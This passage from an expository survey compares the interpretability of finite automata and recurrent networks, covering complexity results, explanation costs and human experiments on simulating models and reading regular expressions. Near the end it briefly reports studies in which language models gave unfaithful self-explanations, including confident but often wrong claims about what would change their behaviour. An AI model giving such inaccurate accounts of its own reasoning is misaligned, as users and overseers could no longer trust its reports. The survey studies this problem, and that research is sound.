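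Horne and Hush (1993), in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, lowered the upper bound to order $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. They also showed that order $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons are enough if every weight is 1 or −1, and order $m$ if each neuron has only two inputs. Under an assumption about how the network encodes the automaton's state, they proved lower bounds that match all three. Ignoring constant factors, an arbitrary automaton with $2^{20}$ states would need about a thousand neurons without these restrictions, and about a million if each neuron has only two inputs.

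For a typical automaton with a million states, a fully connected network of a thousand neurons gives a person roughly as many numbers to read as the table does, because it has about a million weights. The network can be much smaller than the table only when the automaton has a strong pattern, as the one for the twentieth symbol from the end does, and a pattern that strong may also be described in one sentence.

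### What no finite automaton can compute

Some simple rules have no finite automaton. One is to accept only strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. An automaton must be in a different state after reading three a's than after reading four, because three b's should complete the first string but not the second. The same holds for every pair of different numbers, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

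A recurrent network can handle this rule with very few units. In a simplified version, the network stores a number that starts at 1, halves it for every a, and doubles it for every b. If the number ends at 1, the counts match. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe trained networks that do something similar with two hidden units. Each a moves the hidden state closer to one fixed point, and each b moves it away from another. In one network, each a multiplied the distance by about 0.78 and each b multiplied it by about 1.36, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

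These networks had to predict the next symbol in a stream of such strings. After training on strings with up to 11 a's, many also predicted correctly for 12 and 13, and one did so for 18. A different training method, which kept a change to the weights only if it improved the predictions, produced a network that generalized from 42 a's to 49. Other networks learned the harder rule that requires equal numbers of a's, b's and c's.

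*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) reviews proofs that a recurrent network can, in theory, carry out any computation a Turing machine can, which means anything computable in the standard sense. The networks in these proofs store the Turing machine's memory in the digits of their hidden state, so they need numbers with unlimited digits.

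No real network has such numbers. If the halving network stores its number to 32 binary places, that number is the same after 33 a's as after 34. As we saw in the previous section, every network with a fixed number of bits is equivalent to some finite automaton. Hou and Zhou's three-layer networks carry at least thirty numbers from one symbol to the next. At 32 bits each, that gives $2^{960}$ possible states, or about $10^{289}$.

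The kind of gate still affects how a network uses its bits. Marzouk and de la Higuera report a finding by Weiss and colleagues that LSTMs with finite precision can simulate machines that count, while GRUs and simple recurrent networks can't. Judging from the equations, this is probably because an LSTM can keep adding to its cell state, whereas a GRU's hidden state is always a mixture of values between −1 and 1. But a counter with a fixed number of bits can only count up to a limit, so the LSTM is still no more powerful than a finite automaton.

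Wiles and colleagues see little point in describing systems of this size as automata. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is strictly a finite automaton with $2^{2^{35}}$ states, but we understand it better as a general-purpose machine that sometimes runs out of memory. They argue the same about their network that reached 49. A 100-state automaton could describe it, but a description in terms of growth and shrinkage along four directions is shorter and also explains why the network succeeded on strings longer than any in its training data. Limiting the length of the strings a rule accepts can make the automaton larger. Two states are enough to check whether a string has an odd number of a's, but if the rule also sets a maximum length, the automaton has to count the symbols too.

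However, $2^{960}$ is only an upper limit. A network may never enter most of its possible states, and many of the states it does enter may be interchangeable. If a network has learned the three-zeros rule perfectly, its minimal automaton has four states, however many bits the network stores. So a readable automaton may exist for a given network, and the difficulty is finding it and checking that it matches the network.

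### Checking whether a network and an automaton agree

A computer can easily check whether two deterministic automata are equivalent. It starts both in their initial states, feeds them the same symbols, and lists every pair of states they can reach together. If a reachable pair has one accepting state and one rejecting state, some string is accepted by only one of the automata. Otherwise, they are equivalent. The clerk's 10,000-state automaton and the four-state one have at most 40,000 pairs, so a computer could quickly confirm that they accept the same strings.

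Marzouk and de la Higuera studied this question for networks used as language models, which assign a weight to each string instead of a yes or a no. They compared probabilistic automata with networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network's numbers have unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the network and the automaton are equivalent. To prove this, they built a network that matches a single-state automaton exactly unless a chosen Turing machine eventually stops. We could then use an algorithm for equivalence to determine whether any given Turing machine stops, which is known to be impossible.

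Restricting the question to strings up to some maximum length makes it solvable, but the time required can be exponential. This is partly because the maximum length is written in digits, and a thirty-digit number is too large for any computer to count to one step at a time.

They also considered networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution. For these, an algorithm can decide whether the network and the automaton differ by more than a chosen amount $c$ on any string. It checks strings one by one until the remaining strings have a total probability of at most $c$ under each model, so none of them can show a larger difference. The question is NP-hard when limited to strings up to some length. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's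 size.

This last result holds even for networks of very low precision, but the network in the proof ignores its hidden state. The difficulty comes from the probabilistic automaton, which has many possible paths for the same string. So the proof gives no reason to think that the network is harder to analyse than the automaton, and it doesn't cover deterministic automata.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for yes-or-no models. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU recurrent network accepts any string of a given length is NP-hard. For a deterministic automaton, we only need to mark which states it can reach after each symbol. With four states, a two-symbol alphabet and strings of length 20, this takes at most 160 lookups. Checking whether a network matches even the simplest automaton, one that rejects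 everything, on strings of a given length is therefore hard in general.

### What it costs to explain one answer

A person who can't take in a whole model may still want to know why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have formalized several versions of this question and studied how much computation each one needs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

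The three-zeros automaton can illustrate their questions:

- What is the smallest change that would alter the answer? For 10010, which the automaton accepts, changing one symbol is enough.
- What is the smallest set of symbols that guarantees the answer, whatever the others are? For 10001, it is the three zeros.
- Does a proposed set of symbols guarantee the answer? The first two zeros of 10001 don't.
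- If we fix some symbols, how many of the possible strings does the model accept? Among strings of length five that start with 00, it accepts four out of eight.

Barceló and colleagues answered these questions for three classes of model. The first is a kind of decision diagram, which generalises decision trees by letting branches rejoin. The other two, single-unit perceptrons and multilayer networks, are not recurrent.

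| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | harder than NP-complete |
| Check a proposed set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count accepted strings | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry other than "polynomial" marks a problem that probably has no polynomial-time method, and "harder than NP-complete" also rests on standard assumptions. The diagrams do better than multilayer networks on every question, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for plain decision trees. Perceptrons do better than the diagrams on that question and worse on counting, so how the two rank depends on the question.

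The table doesn't list automata, but the three polynomial results also apply to them. A binary automaton turns into one of these diagrams if we fix the string length and draw a fresh copy of the states for each position. With $m$ states and length $n$, the diagram has roughly $m \times n$ nodes.

Marzouk and colleagues compare automata and recurrent networks directly. They study Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's output among the parts of its input. To get the value for one symbol, we add it to every set of the other symbols, measure how much the output changes each time, and take a weighted average. In the variant called baseline SHAP, a reference string fills in the missing symbols. Suppose the three-zeros automaton reads 000, the reference string is 111, and accepting counts as 1. The output drops from 1 to 0 only when all three zeros are present, so each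 gets a value of −1/3.

Computing SHAP values directly for a 20-symbol string involves over half a million sets for each symbol. Marzouk and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for weighted automata, which include deterministic ones as a special case, and proved that the same problem is coNP-hard for ReLU recurrent networks. A second variant, interventional SHAP, fills the gaps with symbols drawn at random, independently of the symbols kept. It is also tractable for weighted automata and hard for ReLU recurrent networks.

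In a third variant, conditional SHAP, the random symbols must be statistically consistent with the ones we kept. Computing it is easy for automata when symbols are independent of one another. But automata lose their advantage when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences with dependent symbols, because the computation is then intractable for them too. These results concern networks with ReLU units, so they may not apply to the gated networks that Hou and Zhou trained.

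Cuartas Granada and colleagues look for two sets of positions in an automaton's input string: a minimal set that guarantees the answer if we keep its symbols, and a minimal set that can alter the answer if we change them. A set is minimal if every position in it is needed, though a smaller set may still exist elsewhere in the string.

To find a set of the first kind, their algorithm starts with all the symbols. It frees one position at a time and checks whether the automaton still gives the same answer for every way of filling the free positions. If not, it restores the original symbol at that position. This takes time of order $k m n^2$ for an alphabet of $k$ symbols, $m$ states and a string of length $n$. For a 20-symbol string, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,200 steps with the three-zeros automaton and about 840 million with the automaton for the twentieth symbol from the end,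 both of which a computer can do quickly.

These explanations can correct a mistake that people might make when tracing a run. In one example, an automaton accepts bbbbb, entering an accepting state after the first two b's and staying there. A person following the path would naturally credit those two symbols for the acceptance. But the automaton accepts every five-symbol string with a b in third place, so the third b alone is enough.

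But one answer can have many explanations. When the clerk's string contained six zeros in a row, any three neighbouring zeros guaranteed the rejection, which gives four explanations, and six pairs of changes would have reversed it. The number of explanations can grow exponentially. Cuartas Granada and colleagues found an average of 50 sets of symbols per string that guaranteed the answer, with 11 symbols in each, and 255 sets of changes that would have reversed it. On about a thousand of their maze problems, in which the string is a path through a maze, the program reached its ten-minute limit before finding every explanation.

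Their largest automaton came from 98 patterns for detecting malicious file transfers. It was nondeterministic, with 30,590 states and about 2.75 million transitions, and their software couldn't convert it into a deterministic one. Engineers can read the patterns one at a time, but the automaton is too large for anyone to read.

### Why machine effort is only a proxy

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people. Cuartas Granada and colleagues likewise say that their experiments measure speed, not whether the explanations mean anything to a human reader. These cautions are justified, because different things are difficult for computers and for people.

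Complexity classes describe how the worst case grows as problems get larger. An NP-hard question about a string of five binary symbols involves only 32 possible strings, so a person can settle it by trying them all. A polynomial-time method may take 840 million steps, which a person working from the automaton's table could not realistically finish, even though the automaton belongs to the "easy" class.

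The results also assume that a computer does the work, which Hou and Zhou's comparison has to rule out. Software can explain an automaton's answers with little computation, which it can't always do for a network, so an engineer choosing between two models of similar accuracy could reasonably prefer the automaton. But this advantage is different from simulatability, and the automaton keeps it even when it is far too large for a person to read.

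The size of a table also doesn't reflect patterns that a person might notice. If the million states for the twentieth symbol from the end are numbered arbitrarily, the table is useless to a reader. If each state is instead named by the last twenty symbols, the reader can see after a few rows that every transition drops the oldest symbol and adds the newest, and doesn't need to read the rest. The two tables differ only in the names of their states, so every result in this section treats them as the same automaton.

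Counting operations comes closer to what a person does, but it gives every operation the same weight. Finding row C in a table of four rows counts as one operation, and so does multiplying −0.4137 by 0.8259. The multiplication takes much longer by hand, and an error in it can carry through to every later step. The ratio of 32,400 to 20 therefore probably understates how much harder the GRU is for a person to run, though by how much depends on how quickly and accurately people do each kind of step.

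## Experiments in which people work out a model's answer by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people run three kinds of model by hand: decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. This measured how often people get the lookups and multiplications right, which counting the steps can't tell us. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, much as a network with a single unit would. The neural networks were tiny, and none was recurrent.

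### Trees, regressions and small networks on paper

Slack and colleagues recruited their participants online, required at least a high school education and paid each person $3.50. They invented four datasets with two, three or five numerical inputs, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of the subject. The datasets were simple enough for all three kinds of model to classify every test case correctly. Each participant received one model of each kind, in random order, and never saw the same dataset twice.

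Participants got the decision tree as a diagram. At each branch, they checked a condition on the inputs and followed the matching line until they reached an answer. They got the logistic regression as a worksheet with one line per input, each with the weight printed and a blank for the product. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the products, adjusted the total by a constant and applied a final formula to the result. For that last step, they could use a search engine as a calculator.

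The network's worksheet repeated these steps for each unit, with one page per layer. Slack and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they reproduce has two such layers. With two inputs, the two-layer network requires 18 multiplications: six in the first layer, nine in the second and three for the output. Hou and Zhou's GRU requires 1,620 for each input symbol.

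After answering, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the model's new answer. In one question, the input *a* went from −85 to −89 while *b* stayed at −17. Participants could still see the tree or their earlier calculations, but the worksheets had no blanks for redoing the arithmetic. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that guessing would score 50% on either task, and repeating the first answer would also score 50% on the second task.

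They analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both | Right on the changed input, among those right on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) | 83% |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) | 72% |
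| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) | 61% |

With the networks, people beat chance on the original input, where guessing would have produced about 465 right answers. On the changed input they got 499 right, or 54%, which Slack and colleagues count as no better than chance. That conclusion depends on a strict correction, in which they multiplied every p-value by 28 because they considered 28 statistical tests. Without the correction, guessing alone would produce a result this far from an even split about 3% of the time. Either way, 54% is a poor score for people who had just worked through the whole network.

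So people can run a small network and still have little idea what it will do with a slightly different input. Those who ran it correctly did somewhat better on the changed input, at 61%, though this may be partly because careful people do well at both tasks. Knowing why a model gave an answer includes knowing what would have changed that answer. Hou and Zhou's argument depends on people having this counterfactual knowledge, but simulating the network gave the participants little of it.

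Participants had no space to run the network again, so the result concerns what people learn from one run, and more time and paper might have raised their score. The clerk with the 10,000-state table could also answer questions about changed inputs only by rerunning it. With a tree, participants could do a second run by following another path through the diagram in front of them, which is probably why they did about equally well on both tasks, with 717 and 719 right answers. The tree's advantage on changed inputs may therefore come from being easy to rerun rather than from people understanding it more deeply.

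Its presentation may also have helped the tree, which was the only model shown as a diagram. The regression and the network shared a worksheet format. On the original input, the regression's lead over the network, 592 to 556, was not statistically significant after the correction, even though the regression needs only a fraction of the arithmetic.

Slack and colleagues also examined whether the number of operations predicts how well people do. They counted each branch of a tree as three operations, so reaching an answer five branches down takes 17 operations and ten branches down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the count only for trees. The regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of counts, and their ranges didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that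 of a different kind of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the largest networks in the study required that many.

### From decision trees to automata

Slack and colleagues did not test an automaton. The closest model they tested was the decision tree, and some of what made it easy should also apply to an automaton. With either one, a person keeps track of one place in a diagram, makes a simple check and follows a line to the next place, without having to do arithmetic or record intermediate numbers.

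Rerunning an automaton on a changed input also takes little work. The path is the same up to the changed symbol, so a person who wrote down the states can start again from there. If no later symbol has changed, they can stop as soon as the new path reaches the same state as the old one at the same position in the string, because the two paths will be identical from then on.

But unlike a path through a tree, a path through an automaton can return to the same state many times, so someone running an automaton by hand has to keep their place in the string as well as in the diagram. In the three-zeros automaton, the machine stays in state A throughout a long run of 1s, so the reader can't tell from the diagram how many of them they have read.

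A tree has a fixed depth, but an automaton needs one lookup per symbol, and a string can be any length. If a person gets each lookup right 99% of the time, they will process 20 symbols without error 82% of the time, but 100 symbols only 37% of the time. This is a reasonable worry because Slack and colleagues saw accuracy decline with longer tree paths.

The effect of a mistake depends on the automaton. The three-zeros automaton returns to A whenever it reads a 1, unless it is already in the trap state, so the next 1 often corrects an earlier mistake. In an automaton that checks whether a string has an odd number of a's, a single mistake puts the reader in the wrong one of its two states, and they stay wrong until a second mistake happens to correct the first.

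A tree's branches also have conditions on the inputs, so the path to an answer gives the reasons for it, whereas an automaton's states may have only numbers. This difference probably matters more for explaining an answer than for finding it, because the participants used the trees well enough even though the inputs were called *a* and *b* and had no meaning either.

Even with decision trees, 213 of the 930 people got the original answer wrong. Hou and Zhou's assumption that a person can follow a diagram looks broadly right, but untrained people working through a diagram once are far less reliable than the clerk who never makes a mistake.

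A limited search found no experiment that showed the same people both an automaton and a recurrent network. A query for human studies of automata extracted from recurrent networks returned nine papers, all about extraction methods or theory. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) is typical. It calls the automaton "more interpretable" at the outset, then measures how faithfully the automaton reproduces the network. Evidence about people therefore has to come from experiments on related models, or from studies in which people read regular expressions and state diagrams with no network for comparison.

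### What makes rules and formulas hard to follow

A transition table is a list of rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which features of such lists slow people down. It used decision sets, in which each line gives a condition and the resulting output. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them, so participants again had no relevant knowledge. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand to imitate what a machine learning system might produce.

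Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and didn't pause for too long. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a recommendation already given, and said whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was correct. The experiments varied the number of lines in the rules (two, five or ten), the length of each line's output, the number of times a condition appeared, and the number of intermediate concepts. An intermediate concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once, either spelled out each time or defined separately under a name.

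Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. Repeating conditions had no clear effect. If this carries over to automata, a few more rows in a table should slow a reader only slightly. But the longest list had ten lines, so the results don't cover a table with thousands of rows.

Defining the concepts separately also made people slower, by about 13 seconds in the medical experiment and 8 in the food experiment. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. This is a reason to be cautious about labelling an automaton's states. A label such as "the string ends in exactly two zeros" helps someone who wants to know what the machine is doing, but someone who only needs the next state may be quicker without it.

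None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think any difficulty showed up as extra time instead, because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They had also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the rest were better than average at the task. The instruction and the exclusions may both help explain why Slack and colleagues found a drop in accuracy with longer trees when Lage and colleagues found none with longer rules.

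Even with the rules in plain view, people found questions about a changed input harder than working out a recommendation. They took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment. They also made more mistakes, even though these questions had only two possible answers, which gave a guess an even chance of being right, while the others required choosing from a list. Counterfactual questions can therefore be hard for models other than networks. A person has to apply the rules to both versions of the input and compare the results, which is more work under any model.

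For arithmetic, the kind of operation seems to matter more than the number of operations. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked 334 people, recruited mostly through university departments and social media, multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Each person answered eight questions, for a total of 2,672 answers. Half the questions were about simulation, such as choosing the number closest to a formula's output for given inputs. The others were about decomposability, such as whether the output stays within bounds as one variable changes.

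Virgolin and colleagues combined the share of right answers with people's confidence into a single score, and fitted this equation to predict it as a percentage:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the formula's size, counting every variable, constant and operation, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. Of these operations, $n_{nao}$ are not basic arithmetic (sines and square roots, for example), and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one such operation is applied directly to the result of another. Adding a variable to a sum raises the size by two and the number of operations by one, so it lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of an expression lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a sine.

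These results fit the suspicion that counting every operation equally understates how hard it is to run a gated network. Such a network applies σ and tanh to sums and feeds the results into further layers and time steps. But Virgolin and colleagues didn't test σ or tanh, and their formulas were only a few operations deep. Their equation also explained only about half of the variation in scores, so its coefficients are rough even for the formulas they tested. And since the score combines simulation, decomposability and confidence, we can't tell from it how often people calculated an output correctly.

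### Seeing how a model works and noticing its mistakes

Hou and Zhou had in mind settings such as nuclear power plants, where it's important to notice when a model is wrong. People might do this better if they can see how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

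The linear model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants could see the multipliers, while others saw only the predictions. All participants saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

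In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. About a fifth of them had no model. For each new apartment, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model's multipliers guessed its predictions best, while those who could see all eight multipliers guessed worst, behind people who had seen only examples of the model's predictions. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to a tenth, produced the same pattern.

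Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for an apartment they invented with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the multipliers stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups followed the model about equally closely. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple model didn't make people follow it more either, even though it was more accurate than they were.

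Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from the later experiments that the details of the model had probably distracted people from the details of the apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the multipliers corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers almost disappeared.

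An automaton might distract people less, because its user needs only one table entry at a time, while a linear model uses all its multipliers for every prediction. But someone tracing states could just as easily miss that a string is unusual. The transition table shows which state the machine will enter next, but a person needs separate knowledge of the task to see that it should have entered a different one.

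### Predicting a network without calculating it

The people who saw only examples of the apartment model's predictions could still guess new ones. If the same is true of neural networks, a network may be reasonably predictable even when nobody can run it by hand. *Evaluating Explainable AI* tests this directly on two networks. The first was an LSTM, a gated recurrent network, that classified sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The second, which wasn't recurrent, predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

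The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second session, which brought the totals to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs without looking back at the examples. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version. They did each test first without explanations and then with them.

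The design stops people from scoring well by judging the reviews for themselves. The LSTM was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample, someone who always judged the reviews correctly would match it about 81% of the time. In the forward test, the LSTM got half of the reviews wrong, so that person would match it only 50% of the time.

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. They could therefore predict a gated network better than chance without doing any of its arithmetic, but their predictions weren't accurate enough to rely on. The film review score is close to the 60% participants got when they calculated the outputs of Slack and colleagues' tiny networks, but the tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison.

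The students then saw one of five kinds of explanation. One of these, LIME, approximates the network near a particular input with a simple linear model and lists the features that mattered most. It raised the students' accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points. On film reviews, the effects of the five kinds ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error were roughly 10 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

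One film-review item shows how an explanation can fail. The network classified a sentence describing "a bittersweet film" as favourable. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. One kind of explanation gave "bittersweet" as the condition for the favourable answer, which doesn't help people predict the answer when that word is missing. The network's answer changed to unfavourable, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

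More recent experiments use language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. These models are built differently from gated recurrent networks and are far too large for anyone to run by hand, so a person can only try to predict their answers.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, showed people an answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with the model's explanation, and asked them to predict the model's answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. It didn't say the same about pork belly, although its explanation would lead a reader to expect that. On general-knowledge questions, when people thought the explanation settled the related question, their prediction matched the model's answer between 77% and 84% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation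 was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test people without explanations, so the scores don't show how much the explanations helped.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. Their 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of this size. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants sometimes changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation. For someone relying on a model, an explanation that raises confidence much more than accuracy could be worse than no explanation.

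Tests on a larger scale usually replace the people with other language models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five models to predict the answers that 18 models gave on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. Some of the predictors were also among the 18. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain from an explanation as a share of the possible improvement:

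$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap to 100%. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men, sparing four women, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, its answer was to swerve.

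An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers by giving information about the task, even if it contains little that is specific to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested three models that answered questions about a passage of text, and used another model to predict their answers. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the share of predictions that exactly matched its answer by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written afterwards. One model's reasoning raised the share by 24 points for that model's own answers and by 18 on average for the other two models' answers, so much of the benefit came from help with the passage.

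It is unclear how well these results apply to people. Chen and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but the task was to judge what followed logically from an explanation. In the experiment with 28 participants, the model used as a stand-in made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Explanations also helped the model far more than they helped people.

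Even when the predictors are models, how much explanations help depends on the material and the predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are harder to predict than answers about tables of patients. Ordinary explanations from two models did not help any of five predictors. After training to explain themselves, the two models made confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, many of which were wrong. These statements helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate.

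## Experiments in which people read or learn an automaton

Programmers often search or check text with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe sets of strings. A textbook regular expression combines symbols by sequence, choice and repetition. For example, `a(b|c)*` describes an a followed by any number of b's and c's in any order. In the 1950s, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that these expressions describe exactly the sets of strings that finite automata accept, so every expression has an equivalent automaton and vice versa.

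Someone who reads an expression and judges whether a string matches it is therefore predicting an automaton's answer, which is a form of forward simulation. However, the reader doesn't have to see or trace the automaton's states. The three-zeros automaton has four states, but the expression `000` matches exactly the strings it rejects, because search tools usually report a match if the pattern occurs anywhere in the string.

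### Judging strings from an expression

For *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension* (2017), Chapman, Wang and Stolee recruited 180 people online who had passed a short test on regular expression notation. Most had programmed before. Each participant received ten of the study's 60 expressions, with five strings for each, and marked every string as a match, not a match or unsure. Thirty people judged each expression. One expression was `RR*`, which means one or more capital R's, so it matches "ARROW", "qRs" and "R0R" but not "qrs" or "98".

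Chapman and colleagues reported scores for 58 expressions, after dropping a pair that contained a typing error. The average score was about 83% correct, with a range from 54% to 95%. Random guessing would give 50%. Always giving the more common answer for an expression would give between 60% and 80%, but participants couldn't know which answer that was. So people who know the notation can predict small automata fairly well from a written description.

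The 60 expressions came in groups of two or three that match exactly the same strings, and so have the same minimal automaton, but people found some versions easier than others. Among three expressions that match a colon or a semicolon, they scored 94% on `(:|;)`, 81% on `[:;]`, and 66% on `[\072\073]`, which gives the two characters as numerical codes. They scored 90% on `deedo|deedodo` and 77% on `deedo(do)?`, where the question mark makes the second "do" optional.

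Chapman and colleagues compared 41 pairs and found that three differed significantly in how accurately people judged strings. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. But two of the three involved numerical codes and passed a stricter threshold, which is good evidence that people find the codes harder. The number of states can't explain that difference, because both versions use the same automaton.

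### When a larger automaton is easier

Chapman and colleagues also counted the states of each minimal automaton, which ranged from two to eight. In an analysis of variance, the number of states was significantly related to how accurately people judged strings (F = 7.63, p = 0.015) and how often they could write a matching string (F = 10.08, p = 0.007). The length of the expression and the style of notation had no significant effect at the 5% level.

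Chapman and colleagues concluded that larger automata were easier to understand. The evidence is better for writing strings, where size and success had a correlation of 0.354. For judging strings, the correlation wasn't significant, and an F value shows only that size is related to accuracy, not whether accuracy rises or falls with size.

The p-values are probably too low. The analysis estimated 45 effects from only 60 average scores. It also treated the 60 expressions as separate cases, although they formed only 26 groups of equivalent expressions, and those in the same group share an automaton. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study to test the effect of size.

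Chapman and colleagues still suggest a plausible reason for the result. A larger automaton may accept fewer strings, which makes it clearer what a matching string has to look like. Two expressions containing the codes for the colon and semicolon seem to illustrate this. The expression `[\072\073]` needs only two states, not counting the trap state, and people scored 66% on it. The expression `t[\072\073]+p` puts a t before the same codes and a p after them, so it needs four states, but people scored 90%. They could probably reject some strings for lacking a t or a p, without knowing what the codes meant.

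An automaton that looks for a seven-letter word has eight states in a row, one for the start and one for each letter, and anyone who can read the word can predict its answers. Another eight-state automaton might have arrows going back and forth between all its states and no short description. Since both have eight states, the number of states is a poor guide to how well people can predict a small automaton's answers.

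The rule could still hold for larger automata. Bai, Clee and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Tools and Strategies Used During Regular Expression Composition Tasks*, report that about 15,000 regular expressions from GitHub had automata averaging 28 states and 75 transitions, well beyond the sizes that Chapman and colleagues tested. Chapman and colleagues also showed participants expressions rather than state diagrams, so their results don't show how hard it is to follow eight states on paper.

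Writing an automaton for a given task requires more than predicting what one will do. Bai and colleagues gave 29 students an hour to write regular expressions for tasks such as recognising an email address, and let them search the web. Only 28 of 94 attempts (30%) passed every test. Most of the students had little or no experience with regular expressions, so they would probably also have done worse than Chapman and colleagues' participants at judging strings. The tests also didn't require a precise rule. For email addresses, Bai and colleagues list the possible solution `.+@.+`, which accepts any text with an @ somewhere in the middle.

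### Reading a diagram of the states

Engineers usually draw a system's states as a state diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. These diagrams extend the plain automaton. Their arrows are labeled with events, such as a button press, and sometimes with conditions or actions. The states normally have meaningful names, such as "Idle" or "ElevatorStopped", unlike the numbered states in the clerk's table.

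A UML state can also contain a smaller diagram, and an arrow leaving the outer state then applies to every state inside it. If an emergency button must stop a lift in any of ten states, a flat diagram needs ten arrows to the stopped state, whereas a hierarchical diagram needs only one, from an outer state that contains the ten. Both diagrams describe the same behaviour, so an experiment that compares them tests the effect of how the behaviour is drawn.

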